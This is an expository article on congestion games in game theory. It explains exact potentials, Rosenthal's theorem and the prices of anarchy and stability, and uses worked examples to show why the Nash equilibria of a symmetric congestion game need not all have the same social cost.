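# Exact potential games and when all Nash equilibria of a symmetric congestion game have the same social cost

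## Congestion games, equilibrium and social cost

A congestion game is a mathematical model of people who share things that become slower or more expensive as more people use them. Drivers on a road network are the standard example, and data on a communication network is another. The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced the class in 1973, and researchers have since applied it well beyond traffic. In *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, Milchtaich (1996) applies a version of it to animals choosing where to feed. He cites an experiment that put six sticklebacks in a tank with food arriving at both ends. On average, the fish split in proportion to the supply, so that none could eat faster by swimming to the other end.

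A game is in equilibrium when no player can gain by moving alone. Much of the theory of congestion games is about how good or bad equilibria are for the players as a group. A narrower question is whether every equilibrium must have the same social cost when all the players are alike.

### Players, resources and loads

The basic game has players numbered 1 to $n$ and a finite set of resources, such as stretches of road. A strategy is a set of resources that a player can use together, such as the stretches that make up one route home. A profile $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$ lists one strategy for each player. The load $n_e(s)$ on a resource $e$ is the number of players whose strategy includes it, and a cost function $c_e$ gives the cost that each of those players pays at that load. Player $i$ pays the sum over the resources in their own strategy:

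$$\text{cost}_i(s) = \sum_{e \in s_i} c_e(n_e(s)).$$

Only the number of users matters, never who they are, and everyone on a resource pays the same for it.

Procaccia, Singh and de Raaij (2026), in *The Price of Anarchy*, give an example with 200 travellers going home from work by one of two routes. Each route has one stretch that takes $k/10$ minutes when $k$ travellers use it and another that always takes 20 minutes. The four stretches are the resources and the two routes are the strategies. If 120 travellers take one route and 80 take the other, their trips take 32 and 28 minutes, respectively.

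### Pure and mixed equilibrium

The 120–80 division is unstable. A traveller who leaves the crowded route slows the other one slightly, by bringing it to 81 people, but still gets home in 28.1 minutes instead of 32. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which no player can lower their own cost by changing strategy while everyone else keeps theirs. Here, a profile is an equilibrium when 100 travellers take each route. Everyone then takes 30 minutes, and anyone who switched would take 30.1.

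Strictly speaking, these are many equilibria, because any 100 of the 200 travellers could take the first route. They differ only in who takes which route, and the total travel time is 6,000 minutes in all of them.

So far each traveller has picked a single route, which is a pure strategy. Players may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* by Nash defines as a probability distribution over pure strategies. The players draw independently, and each cares about expected cost. Suppose all 200 travellers choose their route by tossing a fair coin. Each expects to meet 99.5 others on the chosen route, so the expected load, including the traveller, is 100.5 and the expected trip is 30.05 minutes. The expected time is the same on both routes, so no traveller can shorten their expected trip by changing strategy, and this too is a Nash equilibrium.

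Every finite game has an equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies, but many have none in pure strategies. Rosenthal proved that congestion games in which every player adds the same load always have a pure equilibrium. His proof used an exact potential, a single function of the strategy profile. When one player deviates, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's cost.

### Two meanings of "symmetric"

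The word "symmetric" applies to games and to profiles, and the two uses are easy to run together.

A game is symmetric when all players have the same strategies and exchanging two players exchanges their costs. In congestion games where every player adds the same load, the first condition implies the second, because two players who swap strategies leave every load unchanged and so swap costs. This is why *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games* (2008) can define a symmetric congestion game as one in which any two players have the same strategy set. On a road network, this means that all players share an origin and a destination, which is the definition in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025). Milchtaich uses the word slightly differently, since the players in his games always have the same strategies but may value them differently, and he calls a game "symmetric"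 only when they also have the same payoff functions.

A symmetric profile is one in which every player uses the same strategy, possibly a mixed one. The game with 200 travellers is symmetric, but its pure equilibria are not symmetric profiles, because half the travellers take one route and half take the other. If all 200 took the same route, the trip would take 40 minutes, and a single traveller who switched would take only 20.1 minutes, so no pure symmetric profile is an equilibrium. The only symmetric equilibrium is the mixed profile in which every traveller chooses a route by tossing a coin.

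There are other equilibria besides the even splits and the coin toss. Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues (2020), in *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games*, describe all the equilibria for two parallel roads with the same increasing cost. Some players can settle on the upper road and some on the lower, up to half of the players on each, while the rest randomise so that the expected costs stay equal. Because the game is symmetric, relabelling the players turns one equilibrium into another, but players in the same equilibrium need not behave alike.

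### How much load one player controls

Each of the 200 travellers is a whole car that takes one route or the other, and each car on the congestible stretch adds a tenth of a minute to the trip of everyone using it. Two other assumptions about travellers are common, and whether all equilibria have the same social cost depends on which assumption a model makes.

In a nonatomic game there is a continuum of players, each too small to affect any load. *Routing Games* (Roughgarden 2007) describes a profile of such a game as a flow, which records how much traffic takes each path. Cost functions then take any non-negative amount of traffic, not just whole numbers of cars. A flow is an equilibrium when no path in use costs more than another path with the same origin and destination. The transport researcher John Wardrop formalised the model in 1952, so many authors call these flows Wardrop equilibria.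 A whole car joining a road with load $k$ incurs the cost at $k+1$, whereas a negligible user incurs the cost at the current load.

An unsplittable game has finitely many players, each of whom must put their whole load on one strategy. Roughgarden calls these games atomic and allows players to carry different amounts of traffic. He gives an example with no pure equilibrium, in which one of two players carries twice as much as the other.

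A splittable game also has finitely many players, but each may divide their load among strategies, as a haulage firm might send part of its fleet along each route. Such a player bears some of the congestion they cause, because it also slows their own traffic. Roughgarden points out that when a single player controls all the traffic, selfish routing is optimal.

Splitting differs from mixing, even when the fractions in the split equal the probabilities in the mix. A firm that splits its fleet evenly between two roads puts exactly half of it on each, while a driver who mixes evenly puts a whole car on one road chosen at random, so the loads that other drivers meet are also random. The distinction hardly matters in nonatomic games. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) remark in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that pure and mixed equilibria are essentially equivalent there because each agent carries a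 negligible fraction of the traffic.

### Social cost and the two prices

The social cost of a profile is the sum of all players' costs. This equals $\sum_e n_e(s)\, c_e(n_e(s))$, since each of the $n_e(s)$ users of resource $e$ incurs a cost of $c_e(n_e(s))$. In a nonatomic game, the amount of traffic on a resource replaces the number of users. For a mixed profile, social cost is the expected value of this sum. Roughgarden and Tardos (2007), in *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria*, also consider the highest cost any player incurs, and a result for the sum need not hold for this maximum.

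Two ratios compare equilibria with the best that a central planner could do:

$$\text{price of anarchy} = \frac{\text{social cost of the worst equilibrium}}{\text{lowest possible social cost}}$$

$$\text{price of stability} = \frac{\text{social cost of the best equilibrium}}{\text{lowest possible social cost}}$$

Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed the worst-case ratio, and Papadimitriou named it the "price of anarchy". A price of anarchy near 1 guarantees that every equilibrium has a social cost close to the optimum, so the guarantee depends on which profiles count as equilibria. Procaccia and colleagues count only pure equilibria, while *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games* also includes mixed ones, which can raise the worst-case ratio but cannot lower it. A price of stability near 1 guarantees only that at least one equilibrium is close to the optimum. This weaker guarantee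 suits cases where a designer can propose an outcome and needs only that nobody will want to deviate from it.

The price of anarchy can be much larger than the price of stability. In an example from the 2007 chapter by Roughgarden and Tardos, $k$ players each choose one of two links, and the users of a link share its cost equally. One link costs $k$ in total and the other costs slightly more than 1. If all the players choose the cheaper link, the outcome is an equilibrium and also the optimum. It is also an equilibrium for all of them to choose the expensive link, because each pays 1 and a player who switched alone would pay the full cost of the cheaper link, which is slightly more than 1. The price of stability is therefore 1, and the price of anarchy is nearly $k$.

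### Pigou's two roads

The oldest example of an inefficient equilibrium comes from the economist Arthur Pigou, who discussed it informally in 1920. Two roads join the same two places. One always costs 1, and the other costs $x$ when a share $x$ of the drivers uses it. Each driver has negligible mass, and the total mass is 1.

As long as $x$ is below 1, the variable road has a strictly lower cost, so anyone on the fixed road would do better to switch. The only equilibrium therefore has $x = 1$, with everyone on the variable road. Each person's cost is then 1, and so is the social cost.

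A planner would choose $x$ to minimise

$$x \cdot x + (1 - x) \cdot 1 = x^2 - x + 1.$$

The derivative, $2x - 1$, is zero at $x = 1/2$, where the social cost is $3/4$. Half the drivers still have a cost of 1, and the other half now have a cost of $1/2$. Selfish drivers do not reach this outcome because each compares only their own cost on the variable road, $x$, with 1. Adding a little more traffic to that road raises the total cost of using it by $2x$ per unit, of which $x$ falls on the newcomers and $x$ on the drivers already there.

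Because there is only one equilibrium, the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both $1/(3/4) = 4/3$. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) prove that neither ratio can exceed $4/3$ in a network of any size if each driver is a negligible share of the traffic and every road's cost is a linear function of its traffic.

### The claim and its appeal

Pigou's roads are easy to analyse because they have only one equilibrium. Many other games would be nearly as easy if this argument held: a symmetric congestion game has an exact potential, so all its equilibria have the same social cost, so the worst one can be found among symmetric profiles.

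The price of anarchy refers to the worst equilibrium, and finding it requires, in principle, knowing every equilibrium. Ten drivers choosing among three roads have $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ pure profiles and a continuum of mixed ones. If all Nash equilibria had the same social cost, the price of anarchy would equal the price of stability, and any equilibrium would do, including a symmetric one, which is easier to compute. In a symmetric profile, every driver uses the same probability distribution over the three roads, which two numbers describe. If all three roads are in use at equilibrium, their expected costs must be equal, which gives two equations for the two numbers. Roughgarden uses the cost of an arbitrary equilibrium in place of the cost of the worst for nonatomic games, where he can justify it.

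Without further conditions, though, the claim is false. It holds when there are many users, each of them negligible, and costs never fall as load rises. It also holds when players split their load and costs are affine, that is, of the form $ax + b$. The 200 travellers meet neither set of conditions. Their total travel time is 6,000 minutes in the pure equilibria and averages 6,010 minutes in the coin-tossing equilibrium.

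The gap of ten minutes in 6,000 is small and involves randomising, but equilibria can also differ in social cost when drivers use pure strategies. Feige (2024), in *Selfish Rounting and Price of Anarchy*, considers Pigou's network with two indivisible drivers, a fixed road that costs 2 and a variable road that costs the number of drivers on it. If both take the variable road, each has a cost of 2, neither gains by switching, and the social cost is 4. If they take one road each, the driver on the fixed road has a cost of 2 and the other has a cost of 1. The driver on the fixed road would still have a cost of 2 after switching, so this is also an equilibrium, with a social cost of 3. The equilibrium with the higher social cost is the symmetric one, so a search confined to symmetric profiles would find the right worst case here, even though the reason offered for trusting that search is wrong.

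## What an exact potential is and how to find one

Congestion games with equal loads have an exact potential, but that potential need not reflect how a player's deviation affects the other players. Its existence therefore doesn't show that all equilibria have the same social cost.

### Exact, weighted and ordinal potentials

Let $(s_i', s_{-i})$ be the profile in which player $i$ plays $s_i'$ and all the others play as they do in $s$. A function $\Phi$ of the profile is an exact potential if, for every player $i$, every choice $s_{-i}$ by the others and every pair of strategies $s_i$ and $s_i'$,

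$$\Phi(s_i', s_{-i}) - \Phi(s_i, s_{-i}) = \text{cost}_i(s_i', s_{-i}) - \text{cost}_i(s_i, s_{-i}).$$

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced this definition in *Potential Games* (1996), along with two weaker ones. For a weighted potential, the change in player $i$'s cost equals the change in $\Phi$ multiplied by a positive constant $w_i$, which may differ between players. For an ordinal potential, the two changes need only have the same sign.

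Suppose one player in a game with an exact potential $\Phi$ measures cost in seconds instead of minutes. That player's cost changes are then 60 times the changes in $\Phi$, so $\Phi$ is a weighted potential of the new game, with weight 60 for that player and 1 for everyone else. If all the players squared their costs instead, and those costs were positive, $\Phi$ would generally be only an ordinal potential.

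Any of the three is enough to find the pure equilibria. A profile is a pure Nash equilibrium exactly when no player can lower $\Phi$ by deviating alone. A finite game has finitely many profiles, so $\Phi$ reaches its minimum at one of them, and that profile is an equilibrium. Players who take turns making improving moves also eventually reach an equilibrium from any starting profile, because $\Phi$ falls with every move, so no profile repeats.

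The sizes of the cost changes matter once players randomise, because an expected cost averages over many profiles and a large loss in one can outweigh small gains in several others. An ordinal potential gives only the sign of each change, so it does not show whether this happens.

### A potential for the Prisoner's Dilemma

Monderer and Shapley illustrate the definition with a Prisoner's Dilemma. Their players maximise payoffs, whereas players in congestion games minimise costs. To translate, treat a cost as a negative payoff and reverse the sign of the potential, so that their potential maximiser becomes a potential minimiser. In their convention, with $P$ for the potential, the game is:

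| | Player 2 defects | Player 2 cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 defects** | payoffs 1, 1; $P = 4$ | payoffs 9, 0; $P = 3$ |
| **Player 1 cooperates** | payoffs 0, 9; $P = 3$ | payoffs 6, 6; $P = 0$ |

We need to check four comparisons, two for each player. If player 2 defects and player 1 switches from defecting to cooperating, player 1's payoff falls from 1 to 0 and the potential falls from 4 to 3, so both change by $-1$. If player 2 cooperates, the same switch lowers player 1's payoff from 9 to 6 and the potential from 3 to 0, so both change by $-3$. Player 2's comparisons give the same numbers because the game is symmetric.

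The potential is highest when both players defect, which is the only equilibrium. The total payoff is 2 there, 9 when only one player defects, and 12 when both cooperate, so the potential ranks the outcomes in the opposite order to total payoff. A high value of $P$ means that players have no reason to deviate, even if their total payoff is low.

### Uniqueness, and building a potential step by step

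An exact potential is unique up to a constant. Suppose $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ are both exact potentials of a game. When one player deviates, both functions change by the change in that player's cost, so $\Phi - \Psi$ stays the same. We can get from any profile to any other by changing one player's strategy at a time, so $\Phi - \Psi$ is the same at every profile. All exact potentials of a game therefore have the same minimisers. Ordinal potentials are far less constrained, because any strictly increasing function of an ordinal potential is also an ordinal potential.

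*Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games* (Sandholm, 2009) describes how to compute the potential using the same idea. You can start from any profile and give it any value, then move to another profile by changing one player's strategy at a time, adding the change in that player's cost (or payoff) at each step. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, you can start with 0 at mutual cooperation. When player 1 defects, their payoff rises from 6 to 9, so the potential becomes 3. When player 2 then defects too, their payoff rises from 0 to 1, so the potential becomes 4.

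This procedure gives a number for every profile of any finite game. But in many games the number depends on the order in which the players move, and those games have no exact potential.

### The four-step test

Monderer and Shapley proved that it is enough to check very short cycles. Take two players, $i$ and $j$, and hold everyone else's strategy constant. Player $i$ moves from $x$ to $x'$, player $j$ moves from $y$ to $y'$, then $i$ moves back, and then $j$ moves back. A game has an exact potential if and only if the movers' cost changes sum to zero round every such cycle:

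$$\begin{aligned}
&[\text{cost}_i(x',y) - \text{cost}_i(x,y)] + [\text{cost}_j(x',y') - \text{cost}_j(x',y)] \\
&+ [\text{cost}_i(x,y') - \text{cost}_i(x',y')] + [\text{cost}_j(x,y) - \text{cost}_j(x,y')] = 0.
\end{aligned}$$

One direction is immediate. If the game has an exact potential $\Phi$, each bracket is a change in $\Phi$, and these changes sum to zero because the cycle ends where it began.

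For the other direction, *Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Finite Noncooperative Games* (2026) restates the condition as path independence, meaning that when two players each make one move, the movers' changes have the same total whichever player goes first. Suppose we build $\Phi$ by the step-by-step procedure, with the players moving in numerical order. If two profiles differ only in player $i$'s strategy, then on the path to each we can swap player $i$ with each later player in turn until $i$ moves last, and no swap changes the total. The two paths then differ only in their final step, so the values of $\Phi$ at their ends differ by exactly the difference in player $i$'s cost.

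*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) gives a traffic example that fails the test. Two drivers each choose one of two roads. The first loses 1 if they share a road, and the second gains 1. A third driver wants to avoid both but doesn't affect their payoffs. Starting from a shared road, the first driver gains 1 by leaving, and the second then gains 1 by following. Repeating these two moves returns both drivers to their original road. The four gains sum to 4 rather than 0, so the game has no exact potential. It is not a congestion game, because the two drivers react in opposite ways to the same load.

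Symmetry does not guarantee an exact potential either. Rock-paper-scissors is symmetric but has no pure equilibrium, so it cannot have a potential of any of the three kinds. But a symmetric game with two players and two strategies always passes the test, because each change in one player's payoff around the cycle cancels a change in the other's.

The number of checks grows quickly with the size of the game. With ten players and three strategies each, there are 2,657,205 four-step cycles to check. Sandholm reports a result by Yohei Hino that reduces this to 1,180,980. Hino numbered each player's strategies and showed that checking cycles between neighbouring strategies is enough, because any larger cycle divides into smaller ones whose common sides cancel. Many of the remaining checks still follow from the others. By Sandholm's formula, a game of this size has an exact potential only if its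 590,490 payoffs satisfy 334,612 independent equations, so a game with arbitrary payoffs is very unlikely to have one.

### The derivative test

Some games have a continuum of strategies, as when a firm chooses how much of its load to send down a road. If each player's strategy is a number $x_i$ in an interval and costs are twice continuously differentiable, Monderer and Shapley's condition for an exact potential is that, for every pair of players,

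$$\frac{\partial^2 \text{cost}_i}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j} = \frac{\partial^2 \text{cost}_j}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}.$$

This is the four-step test for very small moves. An exact potential must satisfy $\partial \Phi / \partial x_i = \partial\, \text{cost}_i / \partial x_i$ for every player. Differentiating $\Phi$ first by $x_i$ and then by $x_j$ gives the same result as the reverse order, so the two players' mixed derivatives must agree. When they do, integrating the players' own marginal costs along a smooth path $z(t)$ from any starting profile to $x$ gives the potential:

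$$\Phi(x) = \int_0^1 \sum_i \frac{\partial\, \text{cost}_i}{\partial x_i}(z(t))\; z_i'(t)\, dt.$$

Suppose that two firms each have one unit of load. Firm $i$ sends $x_i$ down a road whose cost per unit equals the total load on it, and the rest down a road that always costs 1 per unit. Its cost is $x_i(x_1 + x_2) + 1 - x_i$. The mixed derivative is 1 for both firms, and an exact potential is

$$\Phi(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_1 x_2 - x_1 - x_2.$$

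If the first road's cost per unit were the square of its load, the mixed derivatives would be $4x_1 + 2x_2$ for firm 1 and $2x_1 + 4x_2$ for firm 2. These are equal only when the firms send equal amounts, so this version has no exact potential. The guarantee of an exact potential for indivisible drivers can therefore fail when players split their load.

### Rosenthal's potential for congestion games

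Rosenthal's 1973 proof makes these tests unnecessary for congestion games with equal loads, because it gives a formula for the potential. For each resource, add up its cost at load 1, at load 2, and so on up to its actual load. Then sum over the resources:

$$\Phi(s) = \sum_e \sum_{k=1}^{n_e(s)} c_e(k).$$

To see that this is an exact potential, let player $i$ switch from $s_i$ to $s_i'$. Resources in both strategies, or in neither, keep the same load, so their terms stay the same. On a resource the player leaves, the load falls by one and the sum loses its last term, $c_e(n_e(s))$, which was the player's cost there. On a resource the player joins, the sum gains $c_e(n_e(s)+1)$, which is the player's new cost there. The total change in $\Phi$ is therefore the player's new cost minus their old one.

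Another way to read the formula is to imagine the players arriving one by one, each incurring the cost of their resources at the moment of arrival. $\Phi$ is the sum of these costs, and it doesn't depend on the order of arrival. Any player considering a deviation can therefore be treated as the last to arrive, and the last arrival incurs exactly their cost in the actual game. Social cost differs from $\Phi$ because it also includes the congestion costs that later arrivals impose on earlier ones.

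The 200 travellers going home by two routes show the arithmetic. If $k$ of them take the first route,

$$\Phi = \frac{k(k+1) + (200-k)(201-k)}{20} + 4{,}000.$$

With 120 travellers on one route and 80 on the other, the potential is 5,050. If one person switches from the crowded route to the other, it falls by 3.9 to 5,046.1. That person's trip also shortens by 3.9 minutes, from 32 to 28.1. The potential reaches its minimum of 5,010 at the even split, well below the social cost there, which is the travellers' total time of 6,000 minutes.

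The proof relies on every player adding the same load, so that the same term drops out whoever leaves a resource. This fails when players add different loads, as a lorry and a bicycle do. Harks, Klimm and Möhring (2011), in *Characterizing the Existence of Potential Functions in Weighted Congestion Games*, study games where players carry different indivisible loads and each player's cost is their load times the cost per unit. They show that a class of cost functions guarantees an exact potential in every such game if and only if all the functions in it are affine. If two players with loads $w_i$ and $w_j$ share a resource with cost $ax + b$ per unit, each adds the same amount, $a w_i w_j$, to the other's cost, as the four-step test requires.

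### Common potential and dummy terms

If $\Phi$ is an exact potential, the difference $\text{cost}_i - \Phi$ does not change when player $i$ deviates, so it can depend only on what the others do. Call it $d_i(s_{-i})$. Then

$$\text{cost}_i(s) = \Phi(s) + d_i(s_{-i}).$$

Conversely, if every player's cost has this form, then $\Phi$ is an exact potential, because the dummy term $d_i$ cancels when comparing two of player $i$'s strategies. A game therefore has an exact potential if and only if each player's cost is a function common to all players plus a dummy term. *Congestion models and weighted Bayesian potential games* describes such a game as the sum of a coordination game, in which all players receive the same payoff, and a dummy game, in which no player's choice affects their own payoff.

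Adding up the costs of all $n$ players gives

$$\text{social cost}(s) = n\,\Phi(s) + \sum_i d_i(s_{-i}).$$

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, again with payoffs, a player's dummy term is 6 if the other player cooperates and $-3$ if the other defects. For example, a lone defector gets $3 + 6 = 9$. The total payoff is $2 \times 0 + 6 + 6 = 12$ if both cooperate and $2 \times 4 - 3 - 3 = 2$ if both defect. Mutual cooperation has the higher total only because of the dummy terms, and neither player can change their own dummy term.

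Without the dummy terms, both players would receive $P$. Their incentives would not change, so mutual defection would still be the only equilibrium, but it would now be the best outcome for both. Candogan and colleagues call the dummy terms of a game its nonstrategic component. They show that changing this component can make a game's equilibria coincide with its Pareto optimal profiles, those in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse.

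In a congestion game the dummy term has an explicit form. Kukushkin (2016), in *A universal construction generating potential games*, works with a wider class of games, in which players may also choose how to use a resource, and writes the potential as a player's own utility plus the same kind of sum calculated without that player. For costs in an ordinary congestion game, this becomes

$$\text{cost}_i(s) = \Phi(s) - \Phi_{-i}(s_{-i}),$$

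where $\Phi_{-i}$ is Rosenthal's sum when player $i$ is absent. The dummy term is therefore $-\Phi_{-i}(s_{-i})$. At the even split of the 200 travellers, the potential is 5,010. Without one of them it would be 4,980, and the difference is that traveller's 30-minute trip. The social cost is $200 \times 5{,}010 - 200 \times 4{,}980 = 6{,}000$, as it should be.

In a symmetric game, the dummy terms are the same function for every player, but its value still depends on the other players' actions. The sum of the dummy terms can therefore differ between profiles with the same potential, and between equilibria.

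### Every finite exact potential game is a congestion game

Monderer and Shapley also proved a converse to Rosenthal's theorem, that every finite game with an exact potential is isomorphic to a congestion game. This means the two games have the same players, strategies and costs after relabelling. *Congestion Games and Potentials Reconsidered* (Voorneveld, Borm and colleagues, 1999) later gave an easier proof.

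The split into potential and dummy terms suggests a short construction for two or more players. There is one resource for each profile $s$, and each player's strategy includes the resources of all profiles in which that player uses it. When the players play $s$, the resource for $s$ is the only one of these that all $n$ players use. It costs $\Phi(s)$ at load $n$ and nothing at any lower load, so each player's cost from these resources is the common potential $\Phi(s)$.

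The dummy terms require another resource for each player $i$ and each combination $s_{-i}$ of the others' strategies. Player $i$ always uses it, and each other player $j$ uses it unless they play $s_j$. Player $i$ is therefore alone on it exactly when the others play $s_{-i}$. Its cost is $d_i(s_{-i})$ at load 1 and zero at higher loads, so it adds the dummy term to player $i$'s cost when the others play $s_{-i}$ and never adds to anyone else's.

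These costs can also be made non-decreasing by adding a large constant to $\Phi$ and subtracting it from every dummy term, which leaves the players' costs unchanged but makes the potential positive and the dummy terms negative. Milchtaich (2013), in *Representation of Finite Games as Network Congestion Games*, proves a stronger theorem, in which the resources are edges of a network with a single origin and destination, and some edges are open to only one player. Players in these constructions have different resources available even if the original game was symmetric, so the theorem does not show that every symmetric exact potential game can be represented as a congestion game with a common strategy set.

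The Prisoner's Dilemma can be written as a congestion game with two resources, both open to each player. We set the cost to 9 minus the payoff, so that all costs are non-negative. "Defect" is then a road that costs 0 for a lone user and 8 each for two users, and "cooperate" is a road that costs 9 for a lone user and 3 each for two. Rosenthal's formula gives $0 + 8 = 8$ if both defect, $0 + 9 = 9$ if one does and $9 + 3 = 12$ if neither does. These values are 12 minus the values of $P$ in the table. They had to be a constant minus $P$, because an exact potential is unique up to a constant and switching from payoffs to costs reverses its sign. This is a congestion game in Rosenthal's sense but an odd model of traffic, because the cost of the "cooperate" road falls when the players share it.

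### Mixed strategies

An exact potential extends to mixed strategies by taking its expected value. For a mixed profile $\sigma$, let

$$\overline{\Phi}(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \sigma}[\Phi(s)].$$

Player $i$'s expected cost is $\overline{\Phi}(\sigma)$ plus the expected value of $d_i(s_{-i})$. The second term depends only on the other players' mixed strategies, so it stays the same when player $i$ changes strategy. That cost and $\overline{\Phi}$ therefore change by the same amount, which makes $\overline{\Phi}$ an exact potential for the game with mixed strategies. A mixed profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when no single player can lower $\overline{\Phi}$ by changing strategy.

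Several players moving together may still be able to lower the potential. When all 200 travellers choose between the two routes by tossing a coin, the expected potential is 5,015, compared with 5,010 at an even split. If one traveller settles on a route, the expected potential stays at 5,015, because both routes have the same expected time. If a second traveller then settles on the other route, it falls to 5,014.95. After all 100 pairs have done this, the travellers are evenly split and the potential is 5,010.

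## Why an exact potential does not by itself fix the social cost

To get from an exact potential to a single equilibrium social cost, we would need two premises:

1. Every equilibrium minimises the potential.
2. Profiles with the same potential have the same social cost.

If every equilibrium minimized the potential, and outcomes with equal potential had equal social cost, then all equilibria would have the same social cost. Both conditions can fail in symmetric congestion games, even with two players.

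Every minimiser of the potential is a Nash equilibrium, but a Nash equilibrium need not minimise the potential. Players at an equilibrium may still be able to lower the potential by changing strategies together.

Symmetry does not ensure that all equilibria have the same social cost. Rosenthal's potential and the social cost both depend only on the loads, so neither changes when two players swap strategies, but equilibria with different loads can differ in both.

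### Equilibria that do not minimise the potential

Suppose two players each choose resource A or resource B. A costs a lone user 2 and costs nothing when both players use it. B costs a lone user 2 and costs each player 1 when both use it. Costs can fall with use when people want to make the same choice, for example of messaging app.

| Profile | Players' costs | Potential | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
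| Both on A | 0 and 0 | 2 | 0 |
| One on each | 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Both on B | 1 and 1 | 3 | 2 |

When both players are on B, each has a cost of 1 and would have a cost of 2 alone on A, so neither switches. When both are on A, each has a cost of 0 and would have a cost of 2 alone on B. Both profiles are equilibria, with social costs of 2 and 0, but only the one on A minimises the potential. Both players would be better off if they moved from B to A together, but moving alone would raise a player's cost.

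Falling costs are unusual in a model of congestion, so it is natural to ask whether the premise holds when costs never fall. For pure equilibria it does hold if every strategy is a single resource, as with parallel roads. It can fail when strategies overlap. Take four resources in a square, with a toll on each row:

| | Left column | Right column | Toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top row** | a | b | p |
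| **Bottom row** | c | d | q |

The cost of each resource a, b, c and d is the number of players using it, and resources p and q each have a constant cost of 1/2. Both players have the same four strategies: the top row {a, b, p}, the bottom row {c, d, q}, the left column {a, c} and the right column {b, d}.

Suppose one player takes the top row and the other the bottom row. They share no resources, so each has a cost of 1 + 1 + 1/2 = 2.5. A player who switched to a column would avoid the toll but share one of the column's two resources with the other player, for a cost of 1 + 2 = 3. Joining the other player's row would raise the cost to 4.5. Any player who deviates alone is therefore strictly worse off, so this is a strict equilibrium, with a social cost of 5.

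If the players instead take the two columns, each has a cost of 2. Switching to a row would raise a player's cost to 3.5, and joining the other player's column would raise it to 4, so this is also a strict equilibrium, with a social cost of 4. No resource has more than one user in either equilibrium, so the potential equals the social cost, which is 5 for the rows and 4 for the columns. To get from the rows to the columns, the first player to move must increase their own cost from 2.5 to 3, which raises the potential to 5.5. The other player's move then lowers it by 1.5.

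Both equilibria are strict, so they remain equilibria under small changes to the costs. The example would therefore still work if the tolls rose slightly with use instead of being constant.

*Load Balancing Congestion Games and their Asymptotic Behavior* (Altman and Touati, 2015) analyses a model of two computing centres that also has wasteful equilibria of this kind. Equal numbers of jobs arrive at the two centres, and each job's owner can process it where it arrives or send it over a link to the other centre. The game is not symmetric, because the jobs start in two different places, but the mechanism is easy to see. Suppose two jobs arrive at each centre. Each job's processing cost is twice the number of jobs processed at the same centre, and a job sent over the link incurs an extra cost of half the number of jobs on the link.

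If every job stays where it arrived, each costs 4 and the total is 16. If the centres swap one job each, processing still costs 4 per job, but the two travelling jobs also pay 1 each for the link, so the total is 18. If they swap all their jobs, each job pays 4 for processing and 2 for the link, and the total is 24. All three profiles are equilibria. If one owner alone brought a job home, the home centre would have three jobs instead of two, and processing there would cost 6, which is at least as much as a travelling job already pays in total. The potentials of the three profiles are 12, 13.5 and 17, respectively.

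The potential in this game is a convex function of the numbers of jobs sent each way. On a convex set, every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. Altman and Touati point out that this does not rule out the two wasteful equilibria, because jobs are indivisible and the set of possible profiles is therefore not convex. Convexity would rule them out only if players could also move by arbitrarily small amounts.

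### Equal potential, unequal social cost

Equilibria can have different social costs even when they all minimise the potential. Let A now cost 1 for a lone user and 2 each for two users, and let B cost 2 for a lone user and 3 each for two. The cost of each resource rises with its own load.

If both players use A, each has cost 2 and would also have cost 2 on B, so this is an equilibrium, with social cost 4. If they use different resources, the player on A has cost 1 and would have cost 3 on B, while the player on B has cost 2 and would also have cost 2 on A. This is also an equilibrium, with social cost 3. The potential is 1 + 2 = 3 at both equilibria, which is its minimum, since it is 5 when both players use B.

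The potential leaves out the cost that a later arrival imposes on an earlier one, which accounts for the difference in social cost. Once the first player is on A, the second pays 2 on either resource, but choosing A also raises the first player's cost from 1 to 2. The dummy terms therefore add up to −2 when both players are on A and −3 when they are on different resources, which gives social costs of 6 − 2 = 4 and 6 − 3 = 3.

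The players are also in equilibrium when one stays on A and the other chooses A with probability $r$. The expected potential is 3 for every $r$, but the expected social cost is $3 + r$, so every number from 3 to 4 is the social cost of some equilibrium.

A small change in one cost breaks the tie in potential. An example in *Tight Inefficiency Bounds for Perception-Parameterized Affine Congestion Games* (Kleer and Schäfer, 2017) shows how much such a change can affect the social cost. A again costs its load. If B costs slightly more than twice its load, both players choose A, and the social cost is 4. If B costs slightly less than that, the only pure equilibria have one player on each resource, and the social cost is just under 3. As B's cost rises past twice its load, the potential minimiser changes and its social cost jumps by a third.

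Strict equilibria can also have equal potentials but different social costs. Suppose two players each choose A or B, where A costs a player 2 alone and 1 when shared, and B costs 3 alone and 0 when shared. Both players choosing A and both choosing B are strict equilibria with potential 3, but their social costs are 2 and 0, respectively.

Outside congestion games the same thing is easy to arrange, because we can choose the dummy terms freely. Imagine two neighbours who pump water into a shared pond and want its level to be exactly 1. They contribute $x$ and $y$, each between 0 and 1. Both care equally about missing the target, and each also suffers from the noise of the other's pump:

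$$\text{cost}_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x+y-1)^2 + y^2, \qquad \text{cost}_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x+y-1)^2 + x^2.$$

The game is symmetric, and $\Phi = \tfrac{1}{2}(x+y-1)^2$ is an exact potential because neither neighbour's choice affects the noise they hear from the other. Given $y$, the first neighbour's best choice is $x = 1 - y$. The equilibria are therefore all the pairs with $x + y = 1$, and each has the minimum potential, 0. The social cost of an equilibrium is $x^2 + y^2$, which is 1/2 if the neighbours contribute equally and 1 if one of them does all the pumping.

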